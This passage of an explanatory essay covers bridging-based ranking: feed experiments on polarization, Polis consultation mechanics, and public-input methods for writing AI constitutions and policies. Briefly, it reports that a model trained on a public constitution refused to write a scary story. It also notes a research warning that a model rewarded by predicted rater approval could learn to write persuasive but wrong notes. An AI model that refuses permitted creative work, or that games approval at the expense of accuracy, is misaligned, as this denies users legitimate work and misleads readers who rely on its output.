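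The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The opposite effects of opposite treatments make the finding more convincing. The treatments also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

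Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree effect similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between participants' warmth toward the two parties, and participants in the longer experiment appeared to cool toward their own side as well as warm to the other. Piccardi and colleagues measured their effect one day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

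In 2023, researchers working with Meta published experiments run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. The experiments put feeds in chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, and none of these changes affected polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared chronological and algorithmic feeds on X for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, but Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization stayed the same.

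Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too indirect. A chronological feed, or one with fewer like-minded sources, can still contain plenty of abuse. Their own experiment removed most of the hostile posts from view and did find an effect. This explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, although the studies also differ in platform, year and political mood. It mainly supports demoting hostility, which differs from rewarding approval across divides.

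### What a browser extension cannot show

An extension changes only the participants' feeds, so their friends go on sharing the same posts. Participants also still see the ordinary feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues think both limits made the effects they measured smaller than those of a full launch.

The bigger gap is that experiments on a few thousand volunteers' feeds cannot change the incentives of the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these incentives gradually change the supply of information for everyone. If a whole platform rewarded approval from both sides, some politicians might court the other party's voters, and the benefit could be much larger than any experiment has measured.

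The effect could also be smaller. People who depend on attention would study the new ranking as closely as the current one. If it rewarded compassionate wording, they could add a personal story and a few kind phrases to the same attack. Observed approval is harder to fake with wording, but it is vulnerable to the coordinated voting that already threatens Community Notes. Only a platform can find out which response would dominate, perhaps by changing the ranking for a whole country or language.

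### What platforms have tried

Facebook has tested diverse approval on comments. Thorburn and Ovadya describe leaked internal documents about the test in Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023). Comments that got positive reactions from diverse audiences were higher in quality, and users were much less likely to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence. This evidence from real reactions is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether readers came to trust each other more.

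X began a related pilot in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), the aim was to highlight posts liked by people who usually disagree. X used early likes to pick candidate posts and asked some Community Notes contributors to rate them. But Social Media Today reported that the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post. The pilot was collecting data for an algorithm and did not test a feed that used one.

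Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could run a trial there without a browser extension. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* describes one that assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the third feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and that its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The third feed did not rank posts by approval across groups, so it is at most related to bridging, but its results suggest that the worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are avoidable.

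Whether platforms would lose money is still unclear. Thorburn and Ovadya say that, according to platform employees, engagement sometimes drops after a well-intended change and later rises above its earlier level, but companies tend to cancel the test before then. The six-month experiment gives this some support on X and none on Facebook. The preprint of the experiment on hostile posts found no significant change in engagement, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says that in the published version, people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Weyl and colleagues propose a different business model in which communities pay subscriptions to give more weight to posts that bring their members together. They also propose subsidies for communities with little money.

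### Is this manipulation?

A ranking designed to change how people feel about their political opponents sounds manipulative, especially if they don't notice it. In the experiment on hostile posts, 74 percent of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. But moving a post far enough down has much the same effect as removing it for anyone who stops scrolling before reaching it.

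The usual reply, which Ovadya makes, is that no ranking is neutral. The experiment partly supports this, since showing people more hostile posts made them feel colder toward the other party. A platform that ranks by engagement may already be changing its users' feelings without intending to.

But part of the objection remains, because participants in these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, and users of a platform that quietly adopted the same ranking would not have. Telling users about the ranking and letting them turn it off would answer most of that complaint, though it would somewhat weaken the ranking's effect on creators' incentives.

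## Gathering public input for policy and for AI models

Unlike a feed, a consultation can ask people directly what they think, but a thousand participants can submit more statements than anyone will read. If the organizer only counts votes, the largest group chooses all the winning statements.

### How a Polis consultation works

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which the organizer posts an open prompt, such as "What problems are you facing?", and usually a few starting statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can submit new statements but cannot reply to existing ones, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic. Moderators either approve new statements in advance or remove bad ones later.

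Few people vote on every statement, so the software decides which one each person sees next. It favors statements that are new, that people tend to agree with, or that help tell participants apart. Gelauff (2026) calculates in *It Takes Three to Converse* that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepted has 121 times the priority of a similar one everyone rejected. A statement that the first few voters reject may therefore reach hardly anyone else.

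Polis first drops people who cast fewer than seven votes and fills each empty cell in the vote table with the average vote on that statement. It then places the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which their votes differ most. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes toward the middle, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the center by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For example, someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is moved to twice their original distance from the center.

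A clustering program next tries sorting the points into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups. Finally, Polis scores each statement by group-informed consensus, which is high only when every group tends to agree:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 start each group's estimated agreement at 50 percent, so one early vote cannot push it to 0 or 100 percent. Passes count toward the total number of votes, so they lower the score.

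### Two bridging rules compared

Max-min agreement, the rule in the earlier example of the Greens and Blues, is simpler. A statement's score is its support in the group that likes it least. In the invented example below, everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 votes on all three statements.

| | Agree (of 80) | Agree (of 20) | Overall support | Max-min | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
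| Statement 1 | 72 | 2 | 74% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Statement 2 | 52 | 13 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Statement 3 | 56 | 8 | 64% | 0.40 | 0.28 |

A majority count picks statement 1, which only a tenth of the smaller group supports. Both bridging rules pick statement 2.

The two rules can also rank proposals differently. Suppose one proposal has 76 and 9 supporters in these groups and another has 44 and 11. Max-min ranks the second higher, 0.55 to 0.45, while the Polis product ranks the first higher, 0.43 to 0.30. Only the product lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another.

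Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, acknowledge that max-min ignores the size of groups and lets the least agreeable one determine the score. They suggest a weighted average of support across groups, in which group g has the weight

e^(α(b − a_g)) × s_g^β

Here a_g is the group's support, b is the lowest support in any group, and s_g is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the average is ordinary overall support. As α grows, it approaches max-min. In the table's example, with β = 1, statement 2 overtakes statement 1 when α passes about 0.75. Choosing α requires a judgment, which no formula can provide, about how far an unhappy minority should be able to hold back a popular idea.

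The result also depends on how the software groups people. Suppose the votes stay the same, but the software splits the 80 people into groups of 50 and 30. Statement 2 has 48 supporters in the first group and 4 in the second, while statement 3's 56 supporters divide in proportion to group size, 35 and 21. Statement 2 then scores 0.13 by max-min and 0.09 by the Polis product. Statement 3 scores 0.40 and 0.19, so it wins under both rules.

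### Polis in public decisions

In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists set up to work with Taiwan's government, used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 remained after the software dropped people who had cast too few votes. The remaining participants split into a group that favored Uber and one that opposed it. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally. Responses depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could be better.

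Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, say that vTaiwan has since involved over 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, though "contributed to" could mean anything from shaping a law to being one of many inputs. In December 2024, vTaiwan helped run a discussion of Taiwan's planned basic law on AI.

Gelauff's study of 119 Polis conversations gives reasons to treat the opinion groups with caution. Polis starts each update from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the final groups. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where the comparison was possible. Neither number is necessarily correct. But organizers and journalists often present the groups as a discovery about the public, and the example above shows how much can depend on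 them.

Organizers also have considerable influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and, according to Gelauff's figures, rejected about 45 percent of the statements participants submitted. Many of the rejected statements may have been duplicates or off topic, but the published data rarely include the reason.

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. The model produces pairs of responses, an AI judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, and further training rewards the model for responses like the ones picked.

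For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also accepted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had attracted junk submissions.

Participants voted on at least 30 statements, if that many were available, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups.

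The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 percent of each group agrees. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behavior to encourage more often than behavior to avoid.

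Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model, 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out key facts, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race.

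Human raters found the models about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness, but the standard model scored 22 points and the public model 0, a difference that was just statistically significant. They label this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap is small either way, because on the usual scale for such scores it means raters would prefer one model about 53 percent of the time.

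The public model's answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans slightly less well than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give political opinions, which is consistent with participants' request for an impartial assistant. It also stated facts more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to take a view.

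The experiment did not measure how closely either model follows its constitution. Lower bias is welcome, but participants were not voting on how the models should score on a bias test.

### From public views to detailed rules

Konya and colleagues aimed for more specific policies, with funding from an OpenAI program on democratic input. They used Remesh, a collective response system in which participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Each person sees only a small fraction of the answers, so a model predicts the missing votes. Konya and colleagues then applied max-min agreement to demographic groups, such as age bands and political parties, instead of opinion clusters.

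GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarized the highest-scoring answers and drafted policy clauses. For each clause, the program found the answer that best supported it, estimated from 0 to 1 how strongly that answer implied the clause, and multiplied the estimate by the answer's max-min agreement. For example, a clause that followed fairly closely (0.8) from an answer with agreement of 0.6 scored 0.48. The organizers chose 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 draft clauses, and experts revised them. A second group of participants then commented, and about 1,000 more people voted on the result.

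They did this for three policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. Overall support ranged from 75 to 81 percent. 87 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported the vaccine policy, which is high for such a divisive topic. But nobody put a policy written in the ordinary way to the same vote, so it is hard to say how much of the support came from bridging.

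People voting on rules may want the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it. For example, two people may both want a user in a mental health crisis to survive but expect different replies to help. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked the public only about objectives and left the rules to seven mental health experts. About 600 Americans took part. The final sets of objectives had 96 to 98 percent support overall and at least 92 percent in every demographic group.

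The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation and judged how far each rule would advance the objectives. A language model grades a response against every rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the final score is the average of these grades, weighted by the experts' judgments. Suppose a response fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 (grade 1) and partly breaks a rule with weight 0.2 (grade −0.5). Its score is (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or about 0.63. On 65 test responses, these scores correlated closely with experts' own ratings (0.84).

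A developer could use the scores to train a model or check one before release. But the method gives experts a lot of power. Near-unanimous support for the objectives does not show that the public would accept the rules, which it never voted on.

### Training on predicted ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback, which uses people's ratings of finished text instead of their views on principles. A program would predict how various kinds of Community Notes raters would rate a draft note, and use those predictions to estimate its note intercept, the score that determines whether it is published. The estimate would serve as the reward for training the language model that writes the notes, so that it learns to write notes that appeal to both sides.

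Li and colleagues present this as a direction for research. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to write bland, inoffensive notes, or notes that are persuasive but wrong. They suggest also rewarding novel drafts. That may help with blandness, but it does little about persuasive errors, which human raters would still have to catch in notes optimized to win their approval.

### Minority concerns and proportional selection

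Choosing only what all groups accept can leave some people's views unrepresented. In the Anthropic experiment, one statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won agreement across the groups, so the public constitution does not cover a question that people evidently cared about.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, illustrate the problem with an example in which a platform chooses three comments to highlight for six users. The three comments with the most diverse approval all appeal to the same two users, and the other four users get no comment they like. Revel and colleagues propose adding a condition called justified representation. If a platform highlights k comments for n users, any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the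 same comment must include someone who approves of a highlighted comment. In the example n/k is 2, so whenever two users like the same comment, at least one of them must like a highlighted comment. The platform then picks the highest-scoring set of comments that meets the condition.

The condition doesn't require the platform to sort users into groups beforehand, so it avoids the problem of redrawn boundaries. In tests on comments about campus protests, applying it gave more people a comment they approved of without lowering the quality of the conversation. The guarantee is modest, because a whole group counts as represented if one member is satisfied. Gelauff also cites a randomized trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by one from Polis.

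Proportional selection works best when the result can be divided. Yang and Bachmann describe a citizens' committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, that used the Method of Equal Shares to distribute half of its arts budget in 2024. Each member controls an equal part of the money, which can go only to projects that member voted for, so a minority can fund something the majority doesn't care about. A constitution is harder to divide, because if it included both the statement favoring the common good and the one favoring liberty, the model would have to choose between them. A sensible compromise would be to use proportional selection to decide which issues people discuss, and bridging to choose rules that apply to everyone.

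### Vague principles, samples and editors

Broad agreement is easiest to reach on vague statements. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities." In the Uber consultation, both sides supported fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber already had enough of it. Huang and colleagues take the low disagreement among their participants as a sign of common ground, but disagreement was probably low partly because the wording was vague.

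A principle can also have effects that voters did not foresee. The public constitution favors the response that is "least scary," and the model trained on it refused to write a scary story. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior or asking them to judge particular cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) makes a related comparison with courts, where judges clarify a general rule by applying it case by case.

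Policies can include more specific rules, but these can get less support. In Konya and colleagues' vaccine policy, 94 percent of people agreed that an assistant should always suggest consulting a medical professional. In the medical advice policy, only 64 percent backed an expert's ranking of which kinds of medical evidence to trust most.

The result also depends on who takes part and who edits. Hispanic people made up 7 percent of Konya and colleagues' samples but 19 percent of the population. In both projects, a few organizers decided which statements or clauses to keep and how to word them. Huang and colleagues tried to limit their own influence by setting moderation criteria in advance, having several people merge statements independently, and publishing the data. These good precautions let outsiders check the editing, but participants could not vote on the final wording.

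### What AI developers do with the results

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February revision based partly on outside feedback. OpenAI was then also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed some parts where they disagreed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI rejected other proposals as too risky, including ones on erotica and on political content tailored to users.

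Anthropic issued a new constitution of about eighty pages in January 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the company had already shown that public input was feasible and led to different principles, but that its rules still lack democratic authorization. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that major developers have explored methods for gathering public input but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

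There is no clear evidence that any major developer has committed to following the public's choices. OpenAI changed its rules in response to its survey, but it decided which changes to accept. That is partly defensible, because a sample of 1,000 people has no obvious authority over a product used around the world, and some popular requests may be dangerous. It would be easier to defend if developers committed beforehand to adopting proposals above a stated level of support, or to explaining each refusal publicly.

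*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes giving sovereign models, which a country develops for its own use, a constitution that the public keeps revising. A government paying for such a model could require its developer to follow the constitution.
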